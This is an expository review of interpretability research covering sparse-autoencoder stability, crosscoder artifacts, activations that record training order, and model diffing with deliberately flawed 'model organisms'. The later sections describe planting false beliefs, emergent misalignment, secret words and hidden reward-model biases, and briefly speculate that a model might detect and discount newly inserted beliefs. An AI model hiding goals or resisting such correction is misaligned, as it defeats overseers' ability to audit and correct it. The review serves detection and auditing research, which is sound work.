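| Model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 |

With 6.6% of the components, the models kept nearly all of their accuracy even though their activations lost most of their variation. The 73.0% share is harder to compare with the other two because the researchers used the same penalty for keeping components in every case but measured errors in activations on a different scale from errors in predictions.

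These figures are medians over all checkpoints, and Bernas and colleagues caution that their results don't show when a concept first becomes useful. They didn't follow individual components through training or choose a threshold for when a set is good enough. To find when a model starts using a feature, researchers would have to remove that same feature at each checkpoint and find the first checkpoint where removing it changes the model's answers.

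## Sparse autoencoders trained twice

When researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder on the same activations with a new random seed, many of the original features don't reappear. To count the missing features, they need a way to match latents between the two dictionaries.

### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE converts an activation vector h into a long list of latent activations z, then rebuilds h from them:

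z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most of z at zero. In a ReLU SAE, one of the two main types, σ turns negative values into zero, and the loss includes an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the latent activations. The other type, a TopK SAE, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

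This loss has many local minima, and the random starting weights influence which one the training reaches. The order of the latents is arbitrary too, so researchers have to match them up by the cosine similarity of their directions. Suppose that one run learns the directions A1 = (1, 0, 0), A2 = (0, 1, 0) and A3 = (0, 0, 1), and another learns B1, B2 and B3, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
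|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.64 |
| A3 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, here A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3. With the usual cutoff of 0.7, A1 and A2 are shared between the runs and A3 is an orphan. The matched pairs have an average similarity of 0.75, even though a third of the dictionary has no match above the cutoff.

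### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% for recurring features came from an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. Their criterion was fairly strict, because a latent's encoder and decoder vectors both had to match the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared. Additional runs produced matches for more latents, but after nine runs, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

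Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the types on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
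|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With a similar number of active latents, the ReLU SAE was more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. That trade-off probably doesn't fully account for the difference in stability, since the SAEs in the second and third rows explain about the same variance and still differ in stability.

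The ranking may not hold in general. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) cite another group that found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, and say that differences in the number of latents that never activate might explain part of the disagreement. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), TopK also had a higher consistency score on DINOv2, an image model, at 0.90 against 0.79 with about 30 active latents.

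### Unstable features in stable regions

The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found each have little effect. They activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and their automatic explanations mentioned substrings more often (39% against 11%). To compensate for the difference in frequency, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This still degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable features did.

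Collectively, though, unstable features fall within regions that recur. For example, suppose that part of a model's activations spreads evenly over a plane. One SAE can cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another can use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both reconstruct every point perfectly with two active latents, but none of their latents match, because each is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5.

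Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, a classifier trained to recognise the directions of unstable features in one SAE worked about as well on SAEs trained with other seeds. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation in another run's.

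This second result is less impressive than it sounds because, by the researchers' measure, the unstable features fill about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The classifier is better evidence that the region is distinctive. The researchers say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

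More training data doesn't eliminate unstable features. As the researchers increased the SAE's training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

Stability did distinguish a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. On the random model, the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of similarity cutoffs. Automated interpretability scores could still be high, as they had been for other random transformers.

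### Wider dictionaries and predictable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on text embeddings from Google's Gemini embedding model, and repeated three of them with a different seed:

| Latents | Active latents | Share matched | Number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 17,856 |

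The share of matched features falls as the dictionary widens, but their number grows 38-fold. Some of the fall may come from doubling the number of active latents, which reduced overlap in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

Peng and colleagues interpret the growth as support for a theory in which models have a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries recover more. Consistent with this, 73% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs, and more common features were more likely to persist. The theory's guarantees don't cover rare features, which are the ones one would expect two runs to disagree on.

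Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

A feature's activation frequency scored only 0.610. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Six statistics together reached 0.869. These figures leave out features that recurred in some runs but not others, so sorting a complete dictionary would be harder.

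Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. Matched features mostly activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches hardly correlated. This suggests that crowded features didn't seem stable just because another run was likely to have some direction nearby.

Lim and colleagues' classifier transferred almost perfectly to Pythia-160M. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, but rescaling the statistics to that model raised the score to 0.772. The classifier could be useful for screening features, but it needs to be checked against real reruns in each new family of models.

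### The Archetypal SAE

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a way to make dictionaries more stable. They had found that ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had an average similarity of only about 0.5 across seeds. An archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For efficiency, it averages a smaller set of representative points, the centres of clusters that the k-means algorithm finds in the activations:

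D = WC

Each direction is a weighted average of the cluster centres, which are the rows of C, with weights given by a row of W. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from its average. Fel and colleagues reported that their dictionaries were about as stable as those from older methods, without a loss in reconstruction quality, and attributed this to the constraint.

Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability to how the dictionaries were initialised. The seeds changed the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data, but every run used the same centres and started W as the identity matrix. Every dictionary therefore began as an exact copy of C, so the distance between any two was zero before training.

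They therefore distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points move closer together during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the result. Any SAE will be perfectly stable across runs with the same seed and data order, but this shows nothing about the model.

To test for stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs random starting dictionaries but kept the centres the same across runs. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and tracked the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from each latent to its nearest counterpart. The archetypal runs began about 0.88 apart and were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK runs with random starts reached about 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence.

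They also tried the reverse, starting ordinary SAEs at the shared centres. The distances in this table come from one-to-one matching, and R² is the explained variance.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

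The ordinary SAE with a shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. This is strong evidence that the constraint didn't cause the stability in these settings. However, the experiments covered only pictures of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, with mostly default hyperparameters. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, such as directions that are easier to interpret.

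Cosine similarity caused a separate problem because the cluster centres contain the mean of the activations, and a large shared mean makes unrelated vectors look alike, as it does with word embeddings.

The centres in Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.362 with one another, which fell to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. In DINOv2 it fell from 0.298 to about zero. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation step that would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Their own experiments used centred activations, so their objection to the shared start doesn't depend on whether Fel and colleagues removed the mean.

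### The same dictionary with different activations

Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still represent an input differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. For example, suppose a dictionary contains unit vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The vector at 60 degrees is the sum of the other two, so an SAE that allows two active latents can represent it with the middle latent alone or with the two outer ones.

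For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.813, but for a given input, the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either. A researcher who uses a latent as a detector therefore has to compare both its direction and its activations across runs.

Nelson and colleagues' changes to the SAE only partly improved the overlap. Allowing negative latent activations raised it to 63%. Their most elaborate version was almost perfectly stable on artificial data, but on Pythia-160M it did slightly worse than the ordinary TopK SAE.

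### Latents that seemed unique to a chat model

Some artifacts come from the tool's loss function and would persist if the seed changed. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in crosscoders, which can compare a base model with its chat version, or two checkpoints. A latent whose decoder vector for the base model has near-zero length looks like a concept that chat training introduced. A crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 of these "chat-only" latents.

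The crosscoder's L1 penalty for each latent is proportional to

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where f is the latent's activation, which both models share, and d_base and d_chat are its two decoder vectors. This penalty can produce false chat-only latents in two ways. In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in the base model but weaker there, and the penalty shrinks its base vector to nothing. In a simplified version with one feature of strength s, f fixed at 1 and a penalty of λ per unit of length, minimising

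½(s − b)² + λb

gives a vector of length b = max(0, s − λ). With λ = 0.5, a concept with strength 2 in the chat model keeps a vector of length 1.5. If its strength in the base model is 0.4, its vector there has length 0, and the concept wrongly appears to be missing.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only one. If both decoder vectors have length 1 and the activation is 2, a single shared latent incurs a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate latents incur 2 + 2 = 4, so the loss is no lower with the shared one.

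To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues scaled each chat-only latent's chat vector to best fit the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model's, and divided the first scale by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Most of the 3,176 latents failed the test. They found similar effects in crosscoders that another group had trained, so retraining alone wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

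They fixed this with BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents in a batch and does not penalise vector length. A concept split into two latents uses two of the allowed activations where a shared latent uses one, so training favours sharing. Most of the resulting chat-only latents passed the test. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of refusal.

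A causal test supported the fix. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens tested, adding the half of the BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific by vector length reduced this difference by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, vector length didn't identify the more important half.

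The corrected method still doesn't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to activate on different inputs. It may also remain sensitive to the seed, because BatchTopK SAEs were about as unstable as TopK ones in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison.

### Noise, or one decomposition among many

Paulo and Belrose argue that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. They point out that many orphans are easy to interpret. One of their SAEs had a latent for definite articles and other common words in legal text, and its best counterpart in another run responded mainly to punctuation and short connecting words. Another reading is that unstable features are noise, in which case researchers could discard them and trust the rest. The rarity and small individual effects of these features support that reading.

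Features with good explanations are weak evidence here, because SAEs trained on random networks produce them too. The recurring subspaces are better evidence against pure noise. So is an experiment in which Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built new SAEs from the most stable ones. After brief training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones, but the training also moved some features towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

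The idea that many decompositions are equally good doesn't fit all the evidence either. About half of the TopK features in GPT-2 came back in at least 95% of runs, which would be very unlikely if each run arrived at one of these decompositions at random. The most plausible reading is that the data determine some directions individually and others only as a group. Peng and colleagues could still be right that atomic features exist, with SAEs failing to recover the rarer ones.

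If a feature is unstable, a researcher may be able to defend a claim about the subspace it belongs to, but not about its particular direction. Claims that a feature is absent are even riskier, because a single run misses many interpretable features that other runs find. The lack of a latent for a concept is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

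## Activations that record when something was learned

Some structure in a model is real and recurs whenever researchers repeat the training, but mainly reflects the order in which the model learned things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the clearest example, a record of training order in a language model's activations.

### Six groups of invented names

The researchers took 16,000 famous people from a database and gave each one an alias, such as the random string "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use facts from its earlier training. For each alias they kept four question-and-answer pairs, such as one about when the person was born. They divided the aliases into six groups of about 2,600 and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on one group after another, for five epochs each.

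They then asked the finished model a new question about each alias, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and averaged the activations within each group. They used the difference between the first and last groups' averages as an axis. All six averages fell along it in the order of training, roughly on a straight line.

The order of the first and last groups is weak evidence because those groups define the axis. The four groups in between fell in the right order in all four training runs, including two that the researchers hadn't used to compute the axis. In any one run, this would happen by chance only one time in 24. An axis based only on groups 5 and 6 also put the earlier groups in order, though axes based on groups 1 and 2 or groups 2 and 3 put a few neighbouring groups in the wrong order.

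The researchers also used probes to test whether individual aliases could be told apart, since group averages can line up even when the aliases themselves overlap too much to distinguish. They trained each probe on 80% of the aliases in two groups and tested it on the other 20%. The probes distinguished group 1 from group 6 with over 90% accuracy. Neighbouring groups were harder to distinguish, especially the early ones. The signal also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where accuracy was about 85%.

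Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels, mixed all six groups from the start of fine-tuning, or used a model that had not been fine-tuned. The signal therefore comes from the staged training, not from the aliases or the probe.

In a two-stage version of the experiment, the two groups overlapped completely along the first two principal components, so PCA would have missed the record of learning order. Features learned early often account for a large share of the variance, but the record of the order lies in directions that account for very little.

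### What the direction tracks

The researchers varied the training to find out what a group's position means:

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat one group as a seventh stage | That group moves to the most recent end |
| Train on one group for 15 epochs instead of 5 | That group moves further towards the recent end |
| Add 30 epochs on all six groups mixed together | The order survives, but accuracy for group 1 against group 6 falls to about 63% |
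| Put every alias in both of two stages, with different questions | A probe tells which stage contained a given question with only about 60% accuracy |

The first result rules out the date of first exposure as what the direction measures. The second shows that the direction reflects the amount of training as well as recency. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a long training stage followed by a very short one would appear in the wrong order.

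The mixed-data result is the hardest to explain by recency, because by the end the model had trained on every group equally recently. Accuracy dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed almost flat. The researchers suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to remove a distinction that doesn't affect the loss. They had switched off weight decay, which can gradually remove unused structure, but this probably made little difference, because at their learning rate a typical decay strength of 0.1 would have shrunk an unused weight by only about 7% over those 30 epochs.

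The last experiment suggests that the model's activations are a much better record of when a name appeared in training than of when a particular fact did. The weak signal for individual questions disappeared after mixed training.

### Confidence and activation size

A simpler explanation is that recently learned names produce larger activations or more confident answers. In the two-stage version, activation vectors at the last token were on average 4.5% longer for the later group. If the lengths are normally distributed, that difference alone would let a probe identify the stage about 62% of the time.

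Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore sorted the probe's training examples into bins by six properties of the activations, including length and largest value, and discarded examples until each bin held equal numbers from both stages. They did the same for seven properties of the model's output scores, including entropy. In each case, the balanced probes did worse than probes trained on equally small random samples at only two of the last ten token positions. When they balanced the examples by how varied and uncertain the model's continuations were, the probes' performance fell by several percentage points at most positions, but a strong signal remained.

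The short post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* offers a related explanation. In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear map from the activations can estimate the score the model had just given the correct token, with an R² above 0.6 in most of the later layers. If the model predicts recently learned text better, a probe for training order might be detecting this score instead. However, balancing the likelihoods of preceding tokens had almost no effect at most positions, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The researchers balanced each family of measures separately, so a combination of them could still explain more.

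### Directions for known and unknown entities

Earlier work had found directions that seem to show whether a model knows about something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four types of entity, some SAE latents activated almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. One responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown" but not to LeBron James.

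These latents affect behaviour. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse nearly every question in a test about unknown entities. Removing the direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the latents represent a form of self-knowledge.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed a similar axis, from names their model had never seen to names it had, and found that this axis also arranged the six groups in training order. A direction that researchers label "knowledge" may therefore partly track recency. For Gemma, this is an inference, because nobody knows when the model last trained on each player or film. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity latents activated more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, but a recency direction would give the same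 result for songs a model had never seen.

What looks like a date could instead be a measure of how well the model knows each name, since it may have partly forgotten names from the early stages. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that both directions might reflect some notion of confidence. Comparing early and late names that the model answers questions about equally well would help separate the two explanations.

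Wrong answers are also an imperfect sign that a model lacks a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model facts one after another by repeating statements of them. The model eventually failed every test question about some of these facts, yet statements of those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. An "unknown" group defined by wrong answers could therefore include facts the model has learned but can no longer retrieve.

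### Order in ordinary pretraining

Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so training on six separate blocks is an extreme case. Early evidence suggested that the order of the data hardly mattered in pretraining. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, counted the sequences that a model could continue word for word and found them spread evenly over the training run.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used a more sensitive measure on the same models. For text that the model trained on at step g, they estimated memorisation at a later checkpoint c as

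[Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Here Y is the average log-likelihood the model gives a text, and ∞ marks text it never trained on. Suppose the log-likelihood of a batch rises from −100 to −94 while that of unseen text rises from −100 to −97. The model has gained 6 on the batch, but 3 of that is general improvement, so memorisation is 3.

Pythia models memorised early batches most strongly at the moment they trained on them, but by the end of the first pass through the data, the final batches were the most memorised. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning-rate schedule explains both findings. A high rate early on makes the model memorise new text strongly but also overwrites earlier text, while a low rate later preserves more. Potts (2026) argues in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* that the word-for-word criterion in *Pythia* was so strict that it probably hid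 the effect.

Training order leaves a trace across the whole run. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) correlated the likelihoods that models assign to their training examples with the position of those examples in training. Pythia and OLMo models tended to assign higher likelihoods to later examples, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1. The researchers detected the correlation in most of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions they tested. They could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass after another 544 billion tokens of training, much as the six-stage order survived mixed training.

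The method also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training. The model's likelihoods strongly suggest that it was trained on the version of the data with duplicates. If so, anyone who relied on the documentation would have used the wrong training order.

These traces are real but tiny for any single text. Even with a correlation of 0.1, guesses based on likelihood about whether a passage came from the first or second half of training would be right only about 53% of the time. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured outputs, not activations. The activations must contain the information in some form, since the outputs depend on them, but nobody has shown that a probe can tell when a model learned an individual fact during shuffled pretraining.

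### A by-product or something a model can use

The order signal may be a by-product of later updates partly overwriting earlier ones. A model may also use the signal, for example to choose between an old claim and a newer one that contradicts it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it further to say which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of that fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that the model can access the information. But the further fine-tuning is much like training a probe, with the whole model as the classifier. The result shows that the information is available, and the researchers don't claim that models use it in normal operation.

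They do suggest that training might reward it because documents on the same topic tend to come close together, so a model could predict better by favouring what it learned recently. This explanation fits poorly with shuffled pretraining, which is when they think the direction formed. They think so because the direction was nearly parallel across independent fine-tuning runs. That evidence is only suggestive, since all the runs started from the same weights and used similar questions, and fine-tuning could have created similar directions each time.

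A model can also favour recent information without using any record of time. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained models on yearly records of 25,000 invented people, some of whose details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on the records in chronological order were good at giving the latest answers but did badly on earlier years, even when the question named the year. When the same records were shuffled, the models trained on them did well on all years.

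Zhao and Zhu explain this with the benefit of knowing the year Y when predicting a value V, such as an employer, for a given person and attribute I. Within a stretch of training, that benefit is the conditional mutual information

MI(V; Y | I)

which is zero if the year adds nothing. In chronological training it is close to zero, because a person rarely changes jobs within a short stretch of records. The model can simply learn the current value and replace it later. With shuffled records, different employers for the same person appear close together, so the model needs the year to choose between them.

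Researchers could test whether models use the order signal by intervening on activations. They could teach a model one answer about an alias in an early stage and a contradictory answer in a later one, without training it to report stages, and then push its activations along the training-order direction. If this made the model switch between the two answers, and equally large pushes along random directions or a confidence direction did not, the model would be using the signal. If only the probe's reading changed, the signal would more likely be a by-product. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list contradictory training data as a subject for future work.

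The answer is also relevant to whether models could resist changes to their beliefs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that a model might detect recently inserted beliefs and discount them, but there is no evidence yet that any model does this.

### Truth probes that might read recency

If a model learned most of the true statements in a probe's training set at one time and most of the false ones at another, the probe could learn to detect how recently the model learned a statement instead of whether it is true. This is an inference from the six-stage experiment, which didn't involve truth probes.

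Its likely size is easy to estimate. Suppose a probe reads only the training stage, with accuracy s, and that stage matches truth for a share q of the statements. If the probe's errors are independent of that match, its apparent accuracy at detecting truth is

qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

With q = 0.9, this gives:

| Training history | Accuracy at reading the stage | Apparent accuracy on truth |
|---|---|---|
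| Separate stages | 90% | 82% |
| Separate stages, then 30 mixed epochs | 63% | 60% |
| Shuffled pretraining, using the 53% estimate above | 53% | 52% |

The danger is therefore greatest for models recently fine-tuned in separate rounds, and small for facts learned in shuffled pretraining. A probe with 82% accuracy could appear to detect truth, but its accuracy would fall to 50% on statements whose truth was unrelated to when the model learned them.

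*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest existing test. The researchers implanted false claims in language models by fine-tuning the models on documents that treated the claims as true, then examined whether probes could still tell these claims from real knowledge. If every implanted claim were false, a probe could succeed by detecting recent training, so they implanted 20 true claims alongside 20 false ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They named training order as one of the confounds they wanted to control for.

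With this control, the probes still caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including three of five about events from before the model's knowledge cutoff. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true claims out of the probe's data, falsehoods about such events became easier to detect. A probe that detects how recently the model learned a claim would produce this change, but so would one that detects other signs that a claim was implanted. For example, the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

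Researchers could use the six-stage setup to test whether a truth probe detects recency instead. They could train the probe on true statements about first-stage aliases and false statements about last-stage aliases, then test it on false statements about first-stage aliases and true statements about last-stage aliases. The probe would stay accurate if it detects truth but score well below 50% if it detects recency.

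## Separating the effect of fine-tuning from run-to-run noise

Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on further data to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or use software. To find out what this changed internally, researchers compare the model before and after fine-tuning, which they call model diffing. This might show whether the model picked up a hidden goal. But the differences they find can also come from chance, the measuring tool, or quirks of the training data that have little to do with the behaviour of interest.

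### Models with planted flaws

To test a diffing method, researchers need models whose changes they already know. They build these models, called model organisms, by deliberately giving a model a flaw or quirk, such as a false belief, and then check whether the method finds it. Hidden flaws can be hard to find. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing competitions in which teams searched for 52 hidden reward-model biases, and some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

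Methods can also show false differences between models, as with the crosscoder latents that wrongly seemed unique to a chat model. Fine-tuning may rotate the direction that represents a feature, and Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated old feature from a new one. If a feature for confessing past faults appears only in the fine-tuned model, the model still may not use it, and it might have been possible to steer the original model towards confessing.

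### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Many model organisms are suspiciously easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 of them, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Type of organism | Number | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents with false claims, such as bad tips for baking cakes |
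| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which also makes the model misbehave more broadly |
| Secret word | 6 | Guessing games in which the model hints at a word it must hide |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Lists of numbers that make the model fond of cats |

The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

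δⱼ = mean of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

The researchers interpreted the vector δ in two ways. First, they used Patchscope, which gives the model a prompt where each of several words appears twice in a row, so the model tends to repeat whatever comes last. They replaced the final activation with a scaled δ and recorded which tokens the model predicted. Second, they steered the model by adding a scaled δ to its activations while it answered ordinary questions.

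For the organism fine-tuned to like cats, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista into one about cat lovers' coffee. At the most informative position, the average share of the top 20 Patchscope tokens that were relevant to the fine-tuning data ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the model and type of organism.

The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each organism had been fine-tuned to do. It could also send a few prompts to both models. A black-box agent could send prompts but didn't see the activation differences. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

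| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a false-fact organism, the agent only has to identify the rough topic, so the 91% mostly measures how well it identified the subject of the training data. The black-box agents also did well on the secret-word organisms, whose responses openly mention their game. Still, the advantage is large, and it grew when the researchers used a weaker version of GPT-5 as the agent (97% against 12%).

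Each organism came from a single training run, but random variation is unlikely to explain these results. Noise might make two models differ, but it wouldn't produce "kitty" in the one model trained to like cats.

### Why the traces are unrealistic

The documents in a narrow dataset all share a topic. A model can therefore reduce its loss on all of them by representing that topic all the time, even when the current text is about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing one component of the fine-tuned model's activations:

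h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned

Here P projects onto the direction of δ, so the model keeps every change from fine-tuning except the part along that direction. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary text it lowered the loss of the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests the constant bias was a form of overfitting. The Gemma model's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but intervening on control directions had a similar effect.

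A flaw that arises in ordinary training may leave no such trace, because the training data cover many topics. When the researchers compared three base models with their chat versions, they found little or no readable difference. They didn't have the real chat data, so they judged relevance from a general description of chat training. Fine-tuning vision-language models on food, biomedical or satellite images left weak traces that sometimes helped the agent.

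The effect of narrow training can even outweigh that of broader training. For five false-fact organisms in each of two models, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the organism with the pretrained base model, even though δ then also included the effect of all the chat training. A method that succeeds on such organisms may therefore fail on a realistic model. Tests on these organisms also favour methods that read activations over methods that question the model.

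Mixing other data into the fine-tuning set reduces the problem. The researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one web document for every ten false ones weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2. However, some models then learned the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace but also weakened the false belief. Using fewer false documents involved a similar trade-off.

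The results for emergent misalignment are the best evidence that much of the trace is a training artifact. Adding unrelated chat data weakened the trace but left most of the misaligned behaviour intact. The trace did not disappear, though, and the agent still outperformed the best black-box agent.

Researchers have begun to check organisms for this problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures what share of the tokens decoded from δ reveal the planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that an organism's interpretability depends strongly on how researchers trained it, so a ranking of detection methods may change with the training method. The same concern applies to newer methods. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activation differences into sentences. The tool names the secret word for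 most of the guessing-game organisms, but its tests cover only narrow, known objectives.

### How far apart two reruns land

Chance is a more serious concern for claims about how much fine-tuning changed a model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests its diffing method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and finds no latents that stand out. This is a useful check on the method, but identical copies have identical activations, so it can't show how much two training runs differ by chance. Measuring that difference requires repeating the fine-tuning with a different seed.

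Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, using three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate correct answers, here 900 of them.
- Preference tuning, which trains it to favour the better of two answers, here with 398 pairs.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct calls.

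They ran each method several times and represented every resulting model as a graph. The nodes are SAE latents from layers 14 and 22, and the same SAEs, trained on the base model, serve for all the models. The edge between latent i in layer 14 and latent j in layer 22 has the weight

wᵢⱼ = mean over 500 texts of zᵢ · zⱼ

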